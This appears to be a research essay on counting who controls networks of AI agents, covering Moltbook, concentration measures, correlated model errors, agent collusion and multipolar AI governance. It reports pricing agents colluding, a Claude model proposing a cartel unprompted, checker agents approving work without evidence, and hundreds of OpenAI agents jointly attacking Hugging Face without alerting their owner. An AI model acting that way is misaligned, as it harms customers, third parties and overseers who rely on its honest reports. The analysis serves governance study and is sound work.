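Only the state can act alone at every threshold, so a network inside one country will always score 1, which could make the count seem pointless. Srinivasan and Lee faced a similar problem when they gave both Bitcoin and Ethereum a coefficient of 1 because most of each network's computers ran the same program. They accepted that other people might not consider the program an essential part, and added that counting "founder and spokesman" as a part would also give Ethereum a score of 1, because of Buterin. If courts reliably prevent the state from halting the agents, the state's row should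 be removed, though Network B would still score 1 at the middle threshold because of the larger cloud.

### How much the method matters

The cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap shows the same split between everyday activity and power over the rules. Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, studied UNI, the token whose holders vote on those rules. Over 90 days in spring 2026, the index for transfers of the token was 386 on the 10,000 scale, equivalent to an effective number of about 26 addresses. Yet two addresses had enough votes to reach the quorum for changing the rules. Others could still vote against them, but two is a very small number for a system promoted as community-controlled. There was also little overlap between the most active addresses and those with power over the rules. Only five of the 50 largest senders held enough UNI to propose a change.

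Liu and colleagues also found that the index for ownership of UNI could range from 109 to 2,336, depending on four choices that the data couldn't settle: which holders to count, which kinds of address to leave out, what period to cover and whether to group addresses that seem to belong to one owner. The effective number of owners therefore ranges from about 92 to about four. Liu and colleagues recommend publishing such results as a range, with the choices stated. This is good advice for networks of agents too, where information about owners is usually worse.

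They also calculated the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, which changed by less than 0.003 over the same range. It is a poor guide to the number of controllers because it is 0 whenever all shares are equal. It would be 0 for Network B's 120 owners, for two clouds with half the agents each, and for a single state that controls everything.

### Counting Moltbook's owners

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 owners on Moltbook, the social network for agents that launched in January 2026. If every owner had an equal share, about 88 agents each, the effective number of owners would be about 17,000.

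Equal shares are very unlikely, because Moltbook put no limit on how fast anyone could register agents. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* cites a post in which Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he directed his agent to register 1 million. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports only that he could register a million in minutes. All three accounts trace back to Nagli. They are fairly good evidence that one person could create a huge share of the accounts, but his actual share remains uncertain by a factor of two.

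The figures below assume that Nagli's accounts are among the 1.5 million, that he is one of the 17,000 owners, and that the other owners have equal shares.

| Nagli's accounts | Effective number of owners | Smallest group with more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 88, like everyone else | 17,000 | 8,501 |
| 500,000 | 9 | 4,251 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 1 |

In the middle row, Nagli's third of the accounts contributes 1/9 to the index, and everyone else together adds only about 0.00003. The effective number falls by more than 99.9 per cent, to about nine, but the smallest group with a majority only halves, to 4,251. The two measures differ because a third of the accounts is far larger than any other owner's share but still well short of half. The effective number may give a better sense of how lopsided the ownership was, while the size of the smallest majority shows that Nagli could not have stopped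 most of the accounts simply by withdrawing his own.

But an account may have no working agent behind it, because registering took one request to the site and didn't require a running model. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports only about 185,000 active agents in a dataset of over 4 million posts. If Nagli's test accounts never posted, they count as registered accounts but not as active agents.

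Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite result in *Form Without Function* by studying the agents' profiles. Among agents with links to their owners' accounts on the social network X, they found 106,916 separate accounts, only eight of which had more than one agent, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. That would put the effective number near 107,000.

The two counts cover different things, which explains part of the gap. Wiz saw every registration up to the end of January, while the profiles came from a crawl that ran until 9 March. But the conclusion about bot farms is too strong, because one person can open many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 98.8 per cent still had the default picture, and the median account had no followers. Throwaway accounts opened in bulk would look like this, but so would an account someone opened just to register an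 agent.

Other evidence suggests that some operators ran several agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) checked 27,270 agents for signs of a shared operator, such as identical posts, matching hours of activity and names that differ only by a number. It found at least one sign in 13.7 per cent of them. Some of these agents may not share an operator, since unrelated agents can copy the same template.

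Counting comments instead of accounts changes the result again. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of about 406,000 comments. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, so Li attributes all four to one person. But Li acknowledges that their comments were more varied than usual, which is evidence against a single operator. The effective number of commenters is at most 34 if the four accounts were separate parties, and below 10 if they were one.

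The result also depends on the period counted. Nearly all of those comments with a usable date were posted on 5 February, and the four accounts' share of comments then fell to 0.5 per cent. The four accounts would therefore appear dominant in a count for the first week of February but not in one for the second.

### Control of Moltbook itself

Moltbook had one operator, however many owners it had. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that agents fetched an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed it step by step. Whoever edited the file could change the behaviour of most of the network within the hour.

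On 8 February, Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, and their average number of actions fell by 88 per cent, from about 33 to four. Around 1 March, it rewrote the instructions and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48 per cent. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may have contributed, and the second has only four days of data after the change. Advice that wasn't a step in the checklist, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect.

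The owners still had considerable control over tasks. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set their agents' beliefs, personality and rules for posting. An owner could also delete the line directing the agent to fetch Moltbook's instructions. The operator could therefore influence tasks only while owners left that line in place, but it could shut an agent out of the site either way.

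Outsiders also had control for a time. Anyone who found a key in the code of Moltbook's public web pages could exploit the database fault that let Nagli pose as agents and edit posts. Other agents would read any altered posts and might obey them. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the last repair came about three hours later. According to Li, the site then went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login token.

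None of the three measures works for that period. They require shares that add up to 100 per cent, but everyone who found the key could reach all the agents, as could the operator. Owners can therefore be counted only if logins are secure.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The sale changed none of the figures, since Moltbook had one operator both before and after it. But control of the site passed from a small company to one of the largest technology companies, which also makes AI models.

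### One owner behind many names

The most serious error in counting owners is to count several names as several parties when they belong to one. Reid and colleagues describe the deliberate version, a Sybil attack, in which one agent poses as many. It can defeat any process that relies on the number of agents, such as a vote or a product rating. Trail of Bits' *Are blockchains decentralized?* (2022) argues that a network can resist this only if extra identities cost something, and that nobody knows how to impose such a cost on an open blockchain without a trusted central party. A directory of verified owners like the one Tomašev and colleagues propose would serve as that party, but it would also have power over who may join.

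Researchers often skip this step even when they could attempt it. Ovezik and colleagues (2025) reviewed measurements of blockchains in another survey titled *SoK* and found that most involved no attempt to group addresses by owner. That omission probably made the blockchains look more decentralised than they were.

Suppose an investigator discovers that one holding company secretly controls 40 of Network B's 120 owners. The wiring diagram and the layers above the owners stay the same, but the owner row changes a lot.

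| Owners in Network B | As registered | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent owners | 120 | 81 |
| Largest share | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| Effective number | 120 | 8.6 |
| Smallest stopping group | 61 | 22 |

The holding company has 4,000 agents, so it needs only 21 of the other 80 owners to pass 6,000. Its share contributes 0.111 to the index, and the other owners together add about 0.006. A simple count of owners would fall by only a third, while the effective number falls by 93 per cent.

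Common ownership can also cross layers, which a table with one row per layer does not show. If the larger cloud provider also owned the maker of the most popular model, every row for Network B would stay the same. But the combined firm could stop at least 7,200 agents, and all 12,000 if every agent on the smaller cloud used the combined firm's model. If owners chose their models without regard to their cloud, it could stop about 9,600. Several real companies now sell both models and computing, so an investigator needs to know which pair of suppliers each agent depends on.

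### Switching, capability and agreements

The stopping group does not measure how long a stoppage would last. If the larger cloud switched off its 7,200 agents, a smaller cloud with 10 per cent spare capacity could take 480 of them, leaving 6,720 stopped, still more than half the network. With 25 per cent spare capacity it could take 1,200, and the larger cloud could no longer keep more than half the network down by itself. The stopping group for clouds would then rise from one to two without any change in market share. This assumes that the smaller cloud would accept the agents and that their owners had prepared to move.

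Counting agents also treats them all as equally useful. Suppose one owner's 100 agents each do ten times as much work as anyone else's. Weighted by work, that owner's share rises from 0.8 to 7.8 per cent, and the effective number of owners falls from 120 to 76. Even this may understate the owner's power if other agents can't finish their jobs without help from the owner's agents. Work, revenue and computing power are all reasonable weights, but they may give different answers.

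Finally, the measures treat parties as separate unless a documented link connects them. A secret agreement between two suppliers has the same effect on the figures as a merger while both keep to it. If Network B's two largest model makers agreed to withdraw service together, they would act as one party with 80 per cent of the agents. The effective number of model makers would fall from 2.6 to about 1.5, and the stopping group from two to one. Agents might also collude without their owners' knowledge, which would affect the owner row similarly. An investigator who suspects an agreement but can't prove it can calculate the figures with and without it and publish the results as a range.

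## When an AI network supports several independent powers

Counting the controllers of an AI network assumes that each could resist the others. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), includes this ability in its definition of competition. It says that several AIs are in competition only if they have different goals, each has only part of the power over the world, and none can destroy or control the others.

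Wu was describing AIs that act for themselves. Where agents act for principals, the definition has to cover the people and organisations behind them, including what they depend on and what they have agreed. That suggests five conditions for a multipolar network:

1. The parties have separate aims.
2. Each can refuse what the others demand.
3. Each can carry on without the others' supplies, or can impose a comparable cost on anyone who cuts it off.
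4. No party outweighs all the rest together.
5. Neither the parties nor their agents act under a standing agreement.

Network C is the best test because its owners hold their own models and machines. Suppose its 120 owners are spread evenly over five states, with 24 owners and 2,400 agents in each. If every government can overrule the owners on its territory, the network has at most five independent powers.

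### Removing the conditions one at a time

Suppose all five governments come to want financial reports that hide a failing bank's losses. None of them would give investors an honest report, but each could still change its mind later and resist the others. That would not be true if they agreed because one government appointed the leaders of the other four. The first condition therefore requires only that no party decides another's aims. Those aims may differ a lot or a little, but the difference matters a great deal to the public, who gain little from rivals that agree.

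If every server contains a remote switch and one government holds the code, that government can halt all 12,000 agents, even though the owners, models and machines stay the same. A party is an independent power only if it can refuse.

The third condition is less absolute, because a power needs either reserves or a means of retaliation, and it can have more or less of each. Suppose one state makes all the chips and a fifth of working servers wear out each year. After a three-year embargo, the other states would still have about 51 per cent of their servers, giving them some time to find another source. They might also be able to retaliate. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that the United States leads in AI but relies on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands for parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can currently replace.

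The fourth condition fails if one state acquires 7,200 agents and the other four have 1,200 each. That state has 60 per cent of the network, but it may still be unable to conquer anyone. If defence takes few agents, 1,200 might hold out against 7,200. If attack takes few agents, even a state with 30 per cent could defeat the others one by one, provided they didn't help each other. The absence of a dominant party is therefore neither strictly necessary nor enough to prevent conquest, though a dominant party is a good reason to worry.

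Timing can matter more than size. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest in which the first powerful AI tries to disable the second before it can defend itself. Let A be the time needed to prepare an attack, D the time needed to prepare a defence, and L the time by which the second AI lags behind the first. The first AI wins if

A < L + D

The time that an AI takes to become powerful cancels out of the inequality, because both AIs need it. In one example, the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3, and the leader almost certainly ends up as the only power. In another, the lag is about 15 days, an attack takes about 30 and a defence about 3, and the leader's chance of winning is 0.3 per cent. The model concerns autonomous AI, but the inequality applies equally well to governments that use AI. Five states with 2,400 agents each could become one power within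 weeks if one of them gained a new capability two months before the others.

Finally, suppose the five governments sign a treaty to use their agents only as a majority of the governments directs. While they keep to it, they act as one party. If any of them can leave at a month's notice, each remains an independent power, and the threat of leaving gives it some influence over the majority. If a government that leaves would lose its servers, it probably has to stay. The fifth condition therefore rules out only agreements that are broad and hard to leave. A shared message format or a promise not to attack hospitals would do no harm. A secret agreement among the agents is more serious, because a government can't leave an arrangement it doesn't know about.

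### Barnett's argument about a single misaligned agent

Barnett's argument that spreading control makes a takeover by a single misaligned agent less likely needs these premises:

1. Many people direct AI systems towards different ends.
2. The systems mostly do what those people direct.
3. Systems that pursue different ends have little reason to join forces.
4. No single system is stronger than all the others together.

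The second premise is the weak one, because a misaligned system is one that fails to do what its user wants in some situation that matters. Its behavior in that situation may come from training it shares with every other copy of the model. If 120 owners fine-tune the same model for 120 different jobs, all the resulting agents may keep the same fault.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the models. Suppose each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would turn its agents against their owners in a certain kind of emergency, and that the models serve equal shares of the agents.

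| Models in the network | Chance that all agents are affected | Chance that more than half are | Chance that some are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 0.01% | 65% |

The table omits the number of owners because it doesn't affect the result. Using more models makes a united revolt much less likely, as Barnett hoped, but makes it more likely that some agents will revolt. This all assumes that the models fail independently.

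### Shared errors

Researchers have tested that assumption on ordinary mistakes, and it does badly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

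k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 judges. Adding more models that were just as alike could never raise the figure above about 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

The choice of test may explain part of this, because some sentences were ambiguous and a model that disagreed with a narrow majority of people was not always clearly wrong. But Kohli got similar results on a task that involved choosing the better of two answers. If the ten models in the table were as alike as Kohli's judges, they would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, so the row for three would be closer.

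Models from the same developer are especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Models agreed more on their errors when they had the same developer or architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. Models may therefore become less independent as they improve.

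Buying from different makers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Judgements read from the models' internal activity had an average correlation of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. But the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading the same activity, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

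For catching mistakes, a more accurate checker usually helps more than a less correlated one. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula implies that both accept about 9.8 per cent of those claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate lowers it to 4.2 per cent.

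There is also some evidence of favouritism. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models acting as judges prefer their own text. An agent choosing between two suppliers' reports might therefore favour the one written by a copy of its own model. If many agents did this, the most popular model would win business for reasons unrelated to quality.

None of these experiments measured the models' goals. Two models can misread the same sentence and still have different goals, and shared mistakes do not give a network of agents a leader. The results are evidence against treating models as independent, but only weak evidence that misaligned models would work together.

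### Collusion across owners

Pricing experiments are more relevant to the question because each agent works for a different seller. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents based on DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices. Two agents that both pursued long-term profit settled on prices 22 per cent above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
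|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Patient agents of two different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

This partly supports Barnett. Giving the agents different aims weakened the collusion, and so did adding sellers beyond three. On that evidence, 120 owners should be much safer than two. But using a smaller model for one seller had almost no effect, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

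High prices don't prove that sellers have made a deal. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish those who cheat. To test for punishment, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's price in the two markets. For example, if both sellers had been charging 1.81 and one was forced down to 1.63, they checked whether the other also dropped to 1.63. Only one of the nine models tested without further training responded in a way that punished cheating. The others often kept prices high by following fixed patterns that had little to do with their rivals.

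Tran and Yu also trained small models to set prices. Some trained against a rival that matched every price cut, so they learned to keep prices high. Others trained against a rival that cheated by cutting prices, and they learned to match the cuts. Both kinds could earn the same cartel profits when playing against copies of themselves, but only the second could make cheating unprofitable, and it did so in four of nine training runs.

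Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers, however the agents arrive at them. That is a sensible view for a competition authority, but how the agents arrive at those prices matters more for judging who has power. Retraining one seller's agent removes its tendency to set high prices, whereas members of a cartel may punish a seller that tries to leave.

Agents have also proposed collusion explicitly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a February 2026 report by the company Andon Labs on a test of how well Claude Opus 4.6 could run a business. During the test, the model proposed common prices to rival agents without being told to form a cartel.

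Replacing one agent may not restore independent checking. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other's work but had drifted into approving it without the required evidence. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a new one from a different maker and kept rewarding approval, the pair resumed the habit in 69 of 90 runs. The rule requiring evidence had been impossible to satisfy, so the habit may have been more a workaround for a bad instruction than a deliberate plot. Either erasing both agents' memories or making the rule possible to follow broke the habit. Even so, a firm that buys its checking agent from a second supplier shouldn't assume that the check will stay independent.

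The largest known case of unsanctioned coordination among AI agents involved a single owner, OpenAI. In July 2026, about 1,200 of its agents shared an unapproved message board, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that some agents cited their peers' actions to justify continuing, and that none alerted the company. According to CyberScoop, the main model behind the attack had been trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Ordinary models may therefore be less prone to this, but the incident still shows that agents can act together on a large scale without an order from their owner.

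### Telling similar behaviour from a command

Agents may behave alike because they share a habit, have an agreement, or follow someone's commands. A shared habit can look like coordination. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) gives the example of two agents that must each choose an option without communicating. If both choose A, they get 3 and 2 points. If they chose at random in the way game theory prescribes, they would average 1.2 each. Copies of one model can do better just because both tend to pick A. People do something similar when they arrange to meet in a city without naming a place and both go to the main station. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether models also settle on such "focal points".

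An investigator can separate the three causes by changing one thing and watching what follows, as Tran and Yu did with prices.

| Cause | If one agent is forced to act differently | If the suspected commander changes the order |
|---|---|---|
| Shared habit | The others carry on as before | Nothing changes |
| Agreement | The others retaliate or try to bring it back | Nothing changes, unless the commander is a member |
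| Command | The others wait for orders or carry on | All the agents change together |

When Moltbook's operator rewrote its instruction file, posting fell by about half, so the file passed the last test. Pricing agents with fixed habits would fail it because they have no commander whose order could change. The causes can also combine, as in a secret loyalty, which is a habit that someone has planted on purpose.

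Barnett's inference therefore holds for commands, because no single person can order all the agents to act when they have many owners, and a large conspiracy is harder to maintain than a small one. Having many owners gives much less protection against a fault that comes from shared training. Protection against such a fault depends more on the number of independently trained models than on the number of owners, and even ten models may behave like two or three.

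### Power that no longer lies with people

A network could meet all five conditions with AI agents, rather than people, as the independent parties. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose influence this way without any AI trying to take it from them.

The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to do the work, and most of what the economy produces is for people to consume. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have long made up around 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent.

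If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to one that doesn't. People who earn less have less to spend, so they have less influence on the market. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to workers. Each change makes the next one easier, because companies can use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

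Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In the first, people stay comfortable while their share of decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the second, people eventually can't afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. In Network C, the first outcome could begin with 120 owners each letting their agents choose investments because their competitors do. Ten years later, the owners might still sign every document without understanding any of them.

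Tom Davidson, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, replied in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own the companies, the land and the computers. If AIs receive no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AIs receive wages, competition among easily copied workers may push them down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever is left.

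Davidson argues similarly that humans with money would still decide which films and ideas succeed, even if AI made all of them. Davidson also argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and that honest AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. Davidson guesses that a world in which AI is aligned but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If humans lost power gradually, they would also have time to respond.

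This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is much less comforting for most people, because Davidson agrees that ordinary citizens could lose their influence to a few owners and officials. Shares and land have value only while a state protects the owner's title to them. Formal authority can also outlast real authority by centuries. British monarchs still assent to every act of Parliament, and none has refused since 1708.

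Davidson also tried to make the best case for the opposing view. In this scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting models for customers. Competition rewards those who hand over control to slightly misaligned AI, and people gradually adopt beliefs that justify doing so. The most plausible route to disempowerment that Davidson could find was therefore through a highly multipolar world. A single authority could forbid the handover, whereas rivals would each have to trust the others not to hand over control.

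Both sides assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts, which it says all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If agents stopped short of replacing the people who maintain and supervise them, those people would keep some bargaining power.

The practical test is whether people could take a decision back. An owner in Network C that rarely intervenes is still a power if it can stop its agents, hire others and survive the loss of income. If stopping them would bankrupt the owner, the agents have in effect become suppliers it can't leave, and the third condition fails.

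### One system under joint control

Several powers can also share a single AI system. The simplest arrangement gives each a veto, but the effect depends on what happens when they disagree. Any one government could stop the five-government server described earlier. If stopping it required the consent of all five, any one could keep it running. The first rule is safer when the main danger is the system itself, and the second is safer when the main danger is that someone will disable a service others depend on.

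Split keys can enforce such rules. The governments could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key into five shares, so that any three shares would unlock the weights but two would reveal nothing. This works well for a stored model, but a model has to be unlocked to run, and whoever has the machines might then copy it. The governments could prevent this by each holding a different stage of the model, like the contributors to Pluralis-8B, as long as nobody collected all the stages.

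Weighted voting gives members different amounts of influence. The best-documented precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built such a system alone in the early 1960s but, as Forethought explains, chose a joint project partly to win goodwill during the Cold War, especially in developing countries.

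The first agreements, signed in 1964, gave members votes in proportion to their expected use. The United States had 60.1 per cent, and a limit on the votes of new members guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. It could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States also needed some European votes for these decisions.

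If the members could not agree within 60 days on a budget, contract or launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. The United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia. The European members could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding.

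Control depended on who managed the satellites as well as on votes. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up, was the manager. The other members accepted this in return for a promise to renegotiate. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and began to transfer management to Intelsat. The members also had some leverage because they owned the ground stations in their own countries, and a global network was of little use without those stations.

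Intelsat declined because its members found alternatives. Some set up domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone business. The Soviet Union's rival system never grew large, but after the Cold War the United States had less reason to seek the support of developing countries. Intelsat was privatised in 2001.

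This ending was fairly harmless for satellites. A joint AI project could fail more suddenly, because a member that copied the model could leave with the whole product in a day. The host country could also seize the machines. One of the open questions Forethought lists is whether the members could enforce their commitments if one of them gained a decisive advantage. Because the United States depends on foreign chipmaking, its partners would have more to withhold than they did in 1964, which would help them enforce those commitments.

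Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* nevertheless proposes a version of Intelsat for AGI. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. If ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, it could make them alone, so its partners' influence would depend on which decisions needed a larger majority. Their influence would also depend on who held the keys and the machines, since a country that held both could ignore a vote it lost.

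These details matter more if the AGI project is a monopoly. Intelsat's members could leave for a cable or a regional satellite, which weakened the organisation but also restrained it. But a member that lost every vote in an AGI monopoly would have no other project to join. The worries about merging Western AI projects apply here too, although foreign governments are harder to dismiss than a company's staff.

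### Conflict and races

One reason Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give for preferring a multipolar outcome is that it improves the odds that some AIs will be friendly. Another is that even a weak humanity might matter as a member of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, adds that rivals tend to combine against anyone who threatens to dominate them, and that a world of many AIs gives people a chance to learn from failures and correct them. The makers of a single dominant AI would have to get everything right the first time.

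The same odds also give a reason to oppose having several independent powers. If twenty independent systems each have a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, about eighteen will not be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could become civilian casualties in a long war between AIs. Millidge warns that competition may also erode values that bring no advantage, and Kulveit and colleagues have a similar fear.

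The safety of a multipolar world depends heavily on whether one hostile system can do great harm before the others stop it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that attackers in cyber security have the advantage when both sides spend little. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. As spending rises, the defender may find and repair nearly all the weaknesses and can gain the advantage. A multipolar world could therefore be much safer if its parties are well defended.

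Competition also discourages caution. In the example where the lag is 15 days, a defence takes 3 days and an attack takes 30, the second party is safe because it can defend itself by day 18. If it spends an extra 21 days testing its AI before using it, its defence won't be ready until day 39, nine days after the leader could attack. It therefore has a strong reason to skip the tests, even if both parties would prefer that everyone did them.

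A single authority could require the tests, but separate powers would have to agree to them and allow inspections so that nobody had to rely on trust. The fifth condition permits a narrow agreement on testing, because such an agreement doesn't let any party direct another's agents. It would be easiest to reach while the leaders were close together and defence was quick, since a party that expected to win within weeks would have little reason to sign.
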